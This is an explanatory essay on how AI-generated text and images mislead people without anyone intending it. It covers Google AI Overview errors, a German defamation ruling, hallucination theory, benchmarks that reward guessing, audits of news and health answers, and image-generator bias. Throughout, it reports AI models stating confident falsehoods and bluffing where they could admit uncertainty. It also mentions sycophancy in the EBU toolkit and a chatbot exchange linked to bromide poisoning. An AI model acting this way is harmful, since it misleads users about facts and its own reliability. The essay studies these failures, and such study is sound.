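# How AI-generated content can distort people's picture of the world without anyone intending it

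## What it means for AI content to mislead without intent

People learn most of what they know about the world from text and pictures that others made. AI models produce a growing share of this material, and some of it is false, one-sided or more certain than the facts justify. It can distort a reader's picture of the world, meaning their beliefs about how things are and their confidence in those beliefs. Sometimes someone intends to mislead the reader, but often nobody does. Unintended distortion is the gap between people's beliefs and the facts that results when AI-generated content misleads them, even though nobody made or spread it for that purpose.

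A silly case from February 2025 shows most of the features of misleading without intent. People in Australia who typed "bees in my computer" into Google could get an AI-written answer, above the ordinary results, claiming that microscopic bees power modern computers. In *No, your computer isn't powered by tiny microscopic bees*, published on Alex Reviews Tech, the technology journalist Alex Kidman describes running the search and traces the answer to an April Fool's post from 2021. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), an essay on how to study such errors, begins with the same case.

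No one in that chain meant to mislead anyone. The author of the post was joking on April Fools' Day, when readers expect jokes, and the software that wrote the sentence about bees had no intention to mislead. Google had already tried to prevent this kind of answer. In May 2024, after jokes about eating rocks and gluing cheese to pizza had appeared in its AI answers, the company announced in *AI Overviews* that it had "limited the inclusion of satire and humor content".

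### How people learn from text, images and AI answers

Philosophers speak of testimony when someone forms a belief because another person told them something. People know their own birthdays this way, from a parent or a document. Testimony works fairly well because speakers usually know something about their subject and usually face some consequence for getting it wrong. Listeners seldom check either condition, relying instead on signs such as fluency, detail and a familiar source. Photographs persuade differently. Making one once required something to be in front of a camera, so viewers treat a photograph as a trace of an event and not merely as someone's account of it.

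Generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI model wholly or largely produced. It can have all these signs even when no event took place and there was no witness.

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next likely word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). The model writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Likely continuations are often true, since much of the training text is true, but nothing in the prediction step checks them against the world. When the result is a plausible statement that is false or invented, researchers call it a hallucination. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports that some people object to the word because hallucinations are false perceptions and these models perceive nothing. In one example, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) invented the phrase "a swan won't prevent a hurricane"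 and asked Google what it meant. The AI answer explained it as a saying about the limits of good intentions, even though there was no joke page it could have misread.

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until the image fits the user's description, using patterns learned from millions of captioned images. The output can look exactly like a photograph, even though the scene never existed.

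The bees answer came from Google's AI Overviews, a system that combines a language model with a search engine. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works alongside the ranking system and Google's database of facts, draws on web pages relevant to the query, and writes a short answer with links to pages as evidence. Engineers call this general technique retrieval-augmented generation. Google argues that it makes hallucination rare, because the model summarises pages instead of writing from its training alone.

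Xu and colleagues tested that argument by sending Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the pages its overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned the point for 7.0% of claims, a cited page contradicted it for 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another for the rest. There was roughly one contradicted claim for every three overviews. The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%, because the researchers' software could not read social media and video pages, and weather pages had often changed before it reached them. Even if every doubtful claim in an overview that cited social media or video had support there, about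 5.3% of claims would still lack support.

This test measures whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. An unsupported claim may be correct. The claim about bees would have passed because the cited page contained it.

Even small error rates matter because AI Overviews reach more than two billion people. Chatbot users choose to open a chatbot, but people encounter AI Overviews without choosing to, and Xu and colleagues point out that many may not realise a machine wrote what they are reading.

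### Misinformation, disinformation and the places where intent could lie

The usual terms for false content classify it by motive. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, defines misinformation as false or inaccurate information that people spread without intending to deceive the public. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone deliberately creates and spreads to deceive the public. Official definitions differ slightly. Diplomatic Courier's *Defining misinformation is critical to combatting it* notes that a British government strategy mentions only inadvertent sharing, while the European Union's adds that sharing in good faith can still do harm. Shao uses misinformation more broadly, for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, and treats disinformation as the deliberate subset.

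Motive is an awkward basis for classifying false content. The moderation nonprofit IFTAS classes hoaxes as disinformation even when they are meant only to entertain. By that rule, the bees post would be disinformation in 2021 and Google's repetition of it in 2025 would be misinformation. A Google AI Overview also presented as fact an April Fool's story that the Welsh journalist Ben Black wrote in 2020 about a town with a world record for roundabouts. Black was "shocked" to find it, according to Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True*. Motives are also hard to see from outside. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe warns that observers may call something misinformation merely because they cannot prove intent, and that deliberate deceivers exploit this.

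With generated content, it helps to ask separately whether the model, the person who publishes its output, and the company that deploys it intend to mislead.

Today's AI models can make ordinary errors without any intent, because a system that predicts likely words can produce a falsehood by the same procedure that produces a truth. (Whether a model could ever deceive in a fuller sense is a separate question.) The publisher may also mislead unintentionally, as when a blogger pastes in a generated paragraph without checking it or a newspaper trusts a supplier. But a publisher who knows the paragraph is false and posts it anyway has turned it into disinformation, whatever the model did. Search engines have long dealt with planted material. In one case of "Google bombing", pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography until Google's algorithm treated the phrase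 as a popular name for the page (Fortune, 2024).

Whether a deploying company misleads without intent is harder to judge, because the company knows that errors will occur. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes several that acknowledge the problem in public documents. Hilton's annual report, for instance, warns of generated content that "appears correct but is factually inaccurate". A company can foresee such errors without intending them, just as a carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash but does not intend the crashes. Foresight does bring responsibility, though, and a company that learns of a particular falsehood and leaves it in place can no longer claim that it didn't know.

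In a German case, two Munich publishers found that searching for the name of one of them plus the German word for "scam" brought up an AI Overview saying that the firm was known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete suggested this search. The overview had mixed in details about unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected those companies to the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, but by their account, a search eight days later still returned much the same text. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the firm with a dubious one.

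In May 2026 the court, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating most of the claims. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because only Google controls the algorithms behind it. The court did not need to find that anyone meant harm. Under the German rule it applied, an injunction requires no fault, and a statement's meaning depends on how a reasonable audience understands it, not on what the speaker intended. Google argued that users know they must check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that readers have no reason to check, because the overview reads as complete and gives no sign of being unreliable. They added that an answer everyone had to verify would lose much of the usefulness that Google claims for it.

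Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google announced an appeal, so the ruling may not last. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) lists related decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm decision can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Whatever that court decides about liability, a statement that no person wrote or believed damaged the publishers' reputation.

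### Error with little human agency

Shao builds a theory around statements of this kind. The essay arranges inaccuracies in a ring by how much human agency they involve. Deliberate deception and badly framed prompts lie at the bottom, where people contribute most. Nearby are falsehoods that result from well-meant interventions, such as guardrails that developers add to align a model with human values. Hallucinations lie at the top, because a user types the prompt but nobody chooses the particular falsehood that results.

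Shao explains how such errors get through using the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which an accident happens only when the holes in several slices line up. The first slice is the training data, which has gaps, biases and jokes that aren't labeled as jokes. The second is the training process, which outsiders can barely inspect. The third is gatekeeping, where filters and fact-checkers face too much material and errors too subtle to catch.

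Shao then divides the research problem into supply (how the messages arise) and demand (how people interpret them and react). On the supply side, the essay separates questions that nobody can yet answer from questions whose answers exist but are unavailable to the model. It also includes the opacity of the systems and the compromises made in gatekeeping. The demand side covers individuals who may trust a fluent and confident tone, groups that pass errors along, and institutions whose fact-checking assumes a human author with an agenda. Shao calls the framework provisional and concedes that any special persuasiveness of hallucinations is still speculative. Supply and demand also overlap, since a user's vague prompt makes a false answer more likely. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) goes further and treats such errors as something that models and people construct together.

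The ring describes who picked the falsehood well, but it describes the decisions around it less well. People at Google decided to put a generated answer above the search results, draw it from the open web, and show it to users who had not asked for one. The Munich judges based responsibility on this kind of control. Shao's category is also very wide. It covers both the swan proverb, which the model made up, and the bees story, which it took from a joke on a web page. These errors need different fixes, because a model that invented less would still repeat the bees story if the search system kept supplying the joke as evidence.

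### Four kinds of distortion

False belief is the obvious kind. A customer reads the Munich overview and concludes that an honest publisher runs subscription scams.

People can also get a wrong sense of proportion without seeing a single false statement. Suppose an image generator draws a man nine times out of ten when users ask for a surgeon. Fact-checking each picture would reveal no errors, since many surgeons are men, but someone who sees hundreds of them may come to overestimate the share of surgeons who are men.

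Missing knowledge is even harder to notice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which argues that regulators rely on too narrow an idea of accuracy, counts answers that oversimplify and leave out important variations as a type of hallucination. A patient might read a correct summary of a drug's usual dose and never learn of the exception for people with kidney disease, which appears three paragraphs down on the cited page. Clicking through would help, but Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

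AI content can also mislead by making people trust a claim too much or too little. An answer that presents an open scientific question as settled can leave a reader more certain than researchers in the field are. Conversely, someone who laughed at the bees example may dismiss a sound medical warning from the same feature, even though Xu and colleagues found that overviews were most faithful to their sources on health, with about 95% of claims supported. In 2024 people also circulated faked screenshots of AI Overviews about smoking in pregnancy, which according to Google never appeared. The fakes were presumably deliberate, so they fall outside unintended distortion, but they added to the same distrust.

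### From a single error to a shared belief

One wrong answer on one screen does little to a society's picture of the world. For it to spread and last, several things have to happen:

1. A model makes an error, or writes something true but lopsided.
2. A person or a company publishes it.
3. A search engine, a social media feed or another AI system selects it from the competing material and puts it in front of people.
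4. Readers believe it, or adjust their confidence because of it.
5. The content, or what people write under its influence, feeds back into the data from which later models learn and later answers draw.

The order can vary. For an AI Overview, the search system first selects pages, then writes and publishes an answer within seconds, without an editor. The answers are also unstable, which Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* attributes to either Google's repairs or the randomness of language models. Kidman likewise found that the answer about bees varied by country. An error may therefore reach some readers and disappear before anyone else can examine it.

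The chain can break at any step, and in the case of the bees it seems to have broken because people didn't believe the answer. Kidman doubted that many people would search for the phrase, and those who shared the answer did so because it was funny. The claims about the Munich publishers were more likely to mislead, because they were dull and plausible and appeared to people who were wondering whether to trust the firm.

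## How language models produce false statements that sound right

The claims about the Munich publishers were false but plausible, like most errors by language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Someone who saw just one of these dates would have had no reason to doubt it.

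Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that training makes a model produce plausible errors and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, revises their argument and adds new experiments.

### Why a model trained only on true sentences would still make errors

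In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, avoids falsehoods.

Language models hallucinate partly because they repeat some of the mistakes in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof links writing to the easier task of telling valid texts from invalid ones.

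A hypothetical quiz consists of short texts to be marked as valid or as errors. Half are valid, in the same proportions as in real writing, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is marked valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of plausible errors.

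A model that does badly on the quiz must also write errors. Suppose it marks an error as valid. Then it gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. Or suppose it marks a valid text as an error, because it gives that text a very low probability. A well-trained base model is calibrated, which here means that it writes texts from the low-probability group about as often as they occur in real writing. So it must sometimes write something from that group. If possible errors far outnumber valid texts, most of what it writes from there will be wrong. The result is a lower limit on errors:

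error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz answers wrong) − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the quiz's threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because it would scale the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down if that fit the training text better.

Suppose, for example, that the only plausible texts are 365 sentences, each giving a different birthday for a stranger, and that the correct one never appeared in the training data. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each sentence a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every sentence as an error and gets the valid half of the quiz wrong. Doubling that error rate of one half gives 1, and δ is zero here. Subtracting 1/364, the ratio of valid sentences to errors, leaves a minimum error rate of 99.7%. The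 model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

Any model trained to match the overall pattern of a body of text has this limit. Writing one word at a time does not cause it, since human speakers do that too.

The proof also helps explain why hallucinations sound right. A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad, so it rarely misspells a word, and it can learn what a birthday looks like. But it cannot learn from patterns which of 365 equally ordinary dates is a particular stranger's birthday. Many of the errors that survive training therefore look like correct statements, and a reader who doesn't know the facts can't detect them from the text alone.

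The expected number of such errors depends on how often facts recur in the training data. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear there exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived an early version of this rule in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

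A statistical method of Alan Turing's links facts the model has seen once to facts it has never seen. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more still to see, and the share of one-off sightings is a good estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicate how often a question will concern a birthday missing from it, assuming people ask about the same sorts of people the training text mentions. The exact formula subtracts corrections, which come to about one percentage point for birthdays and a billion training examples if the model is well calibrated. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

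Other errors need another explanation. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles get many mentions online and few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar weakness when the researchers asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered two or three. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, spells the word out and finds the single D.

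None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue as much in the *Nature* paper, although the website Live in the Future summarised it as showing that the outcome was "structurally inevitable". A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated, because it would no longer imitate real writing. The limit therefore applies to base models, and post-training can move them away from it. This leaves the question of why post-training hasn't moved them further.

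### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, the same guess would earn an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

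Suppose a model guesses on a thousand questions it can't answer reliably, and gets 300 right and 700 wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers will show 300 for this model and 0 for one that answers "I don't know" every time, but it won't show the 700 false answers.

Test designers can set the penalty to match the caution they want. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, they should deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Few designers do this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

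On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. The company's GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The shares of wrong answers below are each model's score without a penalty minus its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

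| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But every model also lost some right answers, so all four got worse by the usual measure. A developer competing on a leaderboard would therefore leave the check out.

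The conflict disappeared when the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, a format they call an open rubric. The models then scored higher with the check than without it, whatever the penalty for errors. When there was no penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Still, stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

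The argument about tests has weaker evidence than the argument about training. The limit on base models is a theorem, and later experiments by other researchers largely agree with it. The argument about tests is partly a claim about how companies behave. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize one particular remedy, but it doesn't show that changing the scores would lead companies to release models that admit uncertainty more often. Companies might not do so if their customers prefer a confident guess to no answer.

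### How often current models hallucinate

A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions it is given. The questions in SimpleQA are obscure (for example, in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president), so the error rates in the table are probably much higher than in everyday use.

Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That was a record at the time, though newer models have since overtaken it. When GPT-5.5 did not get the answer right, it seldom abstained. It gave a wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of those cases, or somewhat over a third of all questions.

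Hallucinations have become less common over the long run. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, reports that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when it reasons before answering, but that they still occur.

### Errors of summary

People often read AI-generated summaries of news stories or web pages. A summary can mislead without inventing anything. Suppose a study of 40 middle-aged men finds that a drug may lower blood pressure over six weeks but makes some of them dizzy. A model might summarise this as "The drug lowers blood pressure." The summary omits the dizziness, applies a result about 40 men to everyone, and drops the word "may". A fact-checker would find some basis for it in the study, but it could still mislead a patient.

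DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that combining many sources into one readable answer inherently loses information. It reduces guidance that depends on context to simple claims, and it can hide disagreement between the sources or how little evidence there is. Outdated advice appears in the same confident tone as settled knowledge. Their paper is an argument about how these systems work and does not measure how often these problems occur.

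The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious sourcing faults, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Another 
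finding, reported in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, is that 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* notes that 81% had some kind of problem when minor faults are included.

An accurate answer with a missing or misleading source could count as a significant failure, so the 45% figure does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The judges also had an interest in the outcome. In the report's foreword, the EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over how AI assistants use their content. Even so, one in five answers had major accuracy problems, which is a high rate for news.

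A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC sorts the faults by type, including invented sources, an over-confident tone, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answer less accurate.

These figures are now old. The assistants had improved somewhat since the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, and have changed again since these results. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 results. By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news.

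Chatbots may mislead people even when they get the facts right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that can state facts correctly but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

### What audits of AI Overviews have found

Google's AI Overviews are a good test of whether search fixes these problems, because the system writes its answers from web pages and links to them. The audit by Xu and colleagues still found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims, or about 5.3% under the assumption most favorable to Google.

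According to one overview, tickets for the Coachella festival were available through the seller AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the claim may well have been true. It is more worrying when an overview contradicts its source. Another overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

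The unsupported claims were unevenly spread. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim had support, while in 2.7% fewer than half did.

This method is better at finding invented claims than mistakes in summarizing. The researchers counted 4.4% of claims as supported even though the pages backed them only loosely. For example, one overview gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars that a source had given for the 2025 ceremony. Because the researchers checked claims one at a time, they could not count a caveat that an overview left out as an error.

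Better sources might help, but researchers disagree about how credible the current ones are. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Aral and colleagues, who found that the sites behind AI Overviews were on average less credible than those in ordinary search results. In Xu and colleagues' own data, the sites cited by overviews were more credible, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of ordinary results.

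The comparison depends on how many ordinary search results are counted. The top link averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the overviews' sources on the same queries. Over the first five links, the two were almost level. The overviews' sources averaged higher when the comparison included weaker links further down the page. Half of all first-page links led to social media and similar sites. Since people pay most attention to the top few results, the overviews' advantage may make little difference to what they read.

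The choice of credibility ratings explains less of the disagreement. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, but the overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with those ratings. The rest may come from differences in the searches. Aral and colleagues ran a fixed set of queries across 243 countries before AI Overviews reached their present scale, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending American queries from spring 2026. Source quality and faithfulness were largely independent, so better sources alone would not fix the unsupported claims.

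For the medical audit *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set OpenAI made to test health advice. For each one, physicians had written down what a good answer should include and avoid. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

An estimated 56.7% of the cited statements that the researchers could check were supported by the pages cited for them (margin of error 45% to 69%). One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but that advice wasn't in any of the pages it cited. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

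Xu and colleagues had found support for about 95% of health claims, but those claims came from only 74 overviews. The gap between the studies probably has several causes. HealthBench questions are longer and harder than trending searches, and the medical team's software was stricter, although the 56.7% already includes a correction for that. The medical team also compared each statement with its own citations, whereas the earlier audit accepted support from any page the overview cited.

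The physicians' criteria made it possible to judge accuracy as well as support. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews. In a check on other answers, its grades matched physicians' grades slightly more closely than physicians' grades matched one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The completeness score is somewhat harsh, because the physicians wrote their criteria for longer answers than Google gives. But missing content also accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors accounted for 11%.

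Errors in what the overviews said could still be serious. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews answering those questions made at least one of them. For example, the physicians warned against advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did better with emergencies, where 94.9% referred the user to care with appropriate urgency.

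The overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility measures. This roughly fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the overviews lose their advantage near the top of the page.

Agnoli and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the medical advice had no relation to how well its citations supported it. Overviews with no citations were about as accurate as the rest. This may be because Google's model answers mainly from its training and then finds links to match, but the study could not test this explanation.

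### Why readers seldom catch the errors

People who are unsure of something usually hesitate or stay vague, but language models often don't. Kalai and colleagues observe that a student bluffing in an exam and a model guessing a birthday will both tend to write "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". Readers normally take such precision as a sign of knowledge. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a language model's prose is coherent whether or not it is accurate, so readers may mistake polish for reliability and not check the claims.

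False statements are harder to spot in an AI answer than in a list of search results. Someone who reads three results may notice that they disagree, but an AI answer merges them into one account, which can hide the disagreement. If a cited page contradicts the answer, the reader will find out only by opening that page.

Most people don't open the linked source. In Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, clicks on ordinary results fell by 38% and searches that ended without any click rose by 33%, Xu and colleagues report. Users were no more satisfied. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Yet people trust AI answers more when they come with citations, according to research cited by Agnoli and colleagues.

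Readers may not learn of an error even after it has harmed them. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors treated him for days before learning that he had consulted ChatGPT. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established exactly what advice he had received. Someone with milder symptoms might never connect them to a chatbot.

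Xu and colleagues mention a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which reading AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. This shows that readers take in what the summaries contain, but it doesn't by itself show distortion, because an accurate summary should change some minds too. The audit doesn't establish whether errors in real overviews lead to false beliefs.

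### What reduces errors, and where the remedies stop

A number of studies have found that letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations. Search works best when the answer is on a reliable page and the model sticks to what the page says. A search system passed on the bees story because the joke was on the page it used, and errors on AI-generated pages can spread in the same way. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters. As Kalai and colleagues point out, when a search finds nothing useful, a model tuned for accuracy scores still has an incentive to guess.

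Abstention addresses the cause more directly, but it also removes some right answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, the agreement check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by thirty percentage points and its right answers by seven. That is worthwhile for someone asking about a medicine, but perhaps not for someone trying to remember an actor's name. The right level of caution depends on the stakes, which users rarely state. Abstaining also does nothing to prevent omissions, since a summary that leaves out its most important caveat may contain no sentence uncertain enough to trigger abstention.

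Checks that compare a model's answers with one another can also miss consistent errors, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. They catch guesses because guesses vary, as Kalai's three birthdays did. But if a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, it may give the same wrong answer every time, pass the check, and repeat the misconception to everyone who asks.

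## What generated images do to perception, memory and trust

When a model repeats a misconception in words, the reader can see the claim and look it up, but errors in pictures are harder to isolate. A writer can mention a judge without giving the judge's age, sex or haircut. A picture of a judge usually has to show all three, so an image generator has to fill in whatever its user didn't specify.

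An image generator fills in details the prompt leaves out with whatever was typical of training pictures with similar captions, which may not be typical of the world. The lighting, the skin and the folds of a robe can all look right while the overall impression is wrong.

### Details that nobody asked for

For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of pictures of people, most of them in various jobs. About 3% of the judges in the pictures were women, compared with 34% of real judges in the United States. The reporters were testing for bias and had not asked for men, and Stability AI, the company behind the generator, had no evident reason to want male judges.

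Unbalanced training pictures explain part of such a gap, but a generator can also exaggerate what it learned. Many generators use a technique called guidance. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction that uses the prompt and one that ignores it, then amplifies the difference. This makes the pictures fit the prompt better but vary less. Suppose two thirds of the training pictures of judges show men, while pictures of people in general are evenly split. A model that imitated its training data would draw two men for every woman. In an idealised version of guidance, a strength of three cubes those odds, so the model draws eight men for every woman, and 89% of the judges are men.

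Image generators can get animals wrong in a similar way. Photographers have taken many pictures of fluffy chicks and of adult peacocks with their tails spread, but far fewer of young peacocks, which are mostly brown and have no such tail. A generator asked for a "baby peacock" may combine the two common types. In 2024, generated pictures of downy chicks with miniature adult tails appeared prominently in Google's image results for the phrase. The people who made them probably just wanted something cute and didn't mean to deceive anyone.

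The motive is often less clear with images of places. The *Culture & Society* page of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, lists AI-generated footage that people shared with claims that it showed recent attacks on Riyadh airport. A generator can produce a convincing airport that doesn't match the real one, and few viewers know Riyadh's terminals well enough to notice. An old video of Dubai airport circulated with the same claims. Whoever first made the claims may have been lying or careless, and the real video misled people about Riyadh just as the generated footage did.

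### Pictures that lose their context

In November 2026, a clip that appeared to show the philosopher Hannah Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism spread widely online. Arendt, who died in 1975, did give filmed interviews, so old footage of her would not be surprising, but this lecture never took place. According to Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026), the creator based the script on her book *The Origins of Totalitarianism* and called it "a dramatized synthesis in her voice — not a direct quotation".

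The creator was open about what the clip was, but such explanations usually sit beside a video, not in it. Someone who downloads and reposts the clip can easily leave the explanation out, so the next viewer sees what looks like an old film, without anyone having to lie. The distortion is fairly mild in Arendt's case because the script paraphrases ideas from the book, but people may now quote sentences that Arendt never wrote.

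People can also share a picture in a false context. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes a generated explosion clip that had circulated since 2025. By October 2026, people were sharing it as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. Whoever first added that claim may well have known it was false, but many who passed it on may have believed it.

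Context can often mislead people without any generated content. A Full Fact report on British politics warned that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

### How much of it is deception

Individual cases cannot show how often AI content misleads by accident. Two larger collections help a little.

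*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) studies 91,452 misleading posts on the social network X from January 2023 to January 2025. Each post had a correction rated "helpful" in Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. The researchers ran the corrections through a language model, which classified 4,577 of the posts, about 5%, as containing AI-generated content.

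That share is a rough estimate. When three research assistants checked 400 posts, they saw AI content in 75% of those the model had flagged and in 22% of those it had not. They also disagreed with one another fairly often. If their judgements were right, the model missed far more AI-generated posts than it found.

The researchers then had a language model classify 1,500 posts of each kind by topic and tone. It labelled 30.4% of the AI-generated posts as entertainment, against 16.6% of the others. The AI-generated posts were more often positive in tone (24% against 16%) and less often about health (2.3% against 9.4%). The researchers also found that AI-generated posts received 34% more likes and about 10% more views and reposts, after allowing for media type, account size, account age and other factors. The model rated the AI-generated posts as slightly less harmful than other misleading posts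 and about equally believable.

The entertainment category is defined by topic, so it could include both a fake advertisement in which a film star recommends an investment and a joke about the same film star. Because the data do not record intent, they cannot show how much of this material began as harmless fun. They also cover only posts that somebody corrected, so a plausible generated picture that nobody questioned would not appear in them.

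The second collection, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by Full Fact with the University of Westminster, examines 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. People saw them tens of millions of times. The analysts judged 94 to be substantively false or misleading and the other 18 to be only narrowly inaccurate. They thought 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as social unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

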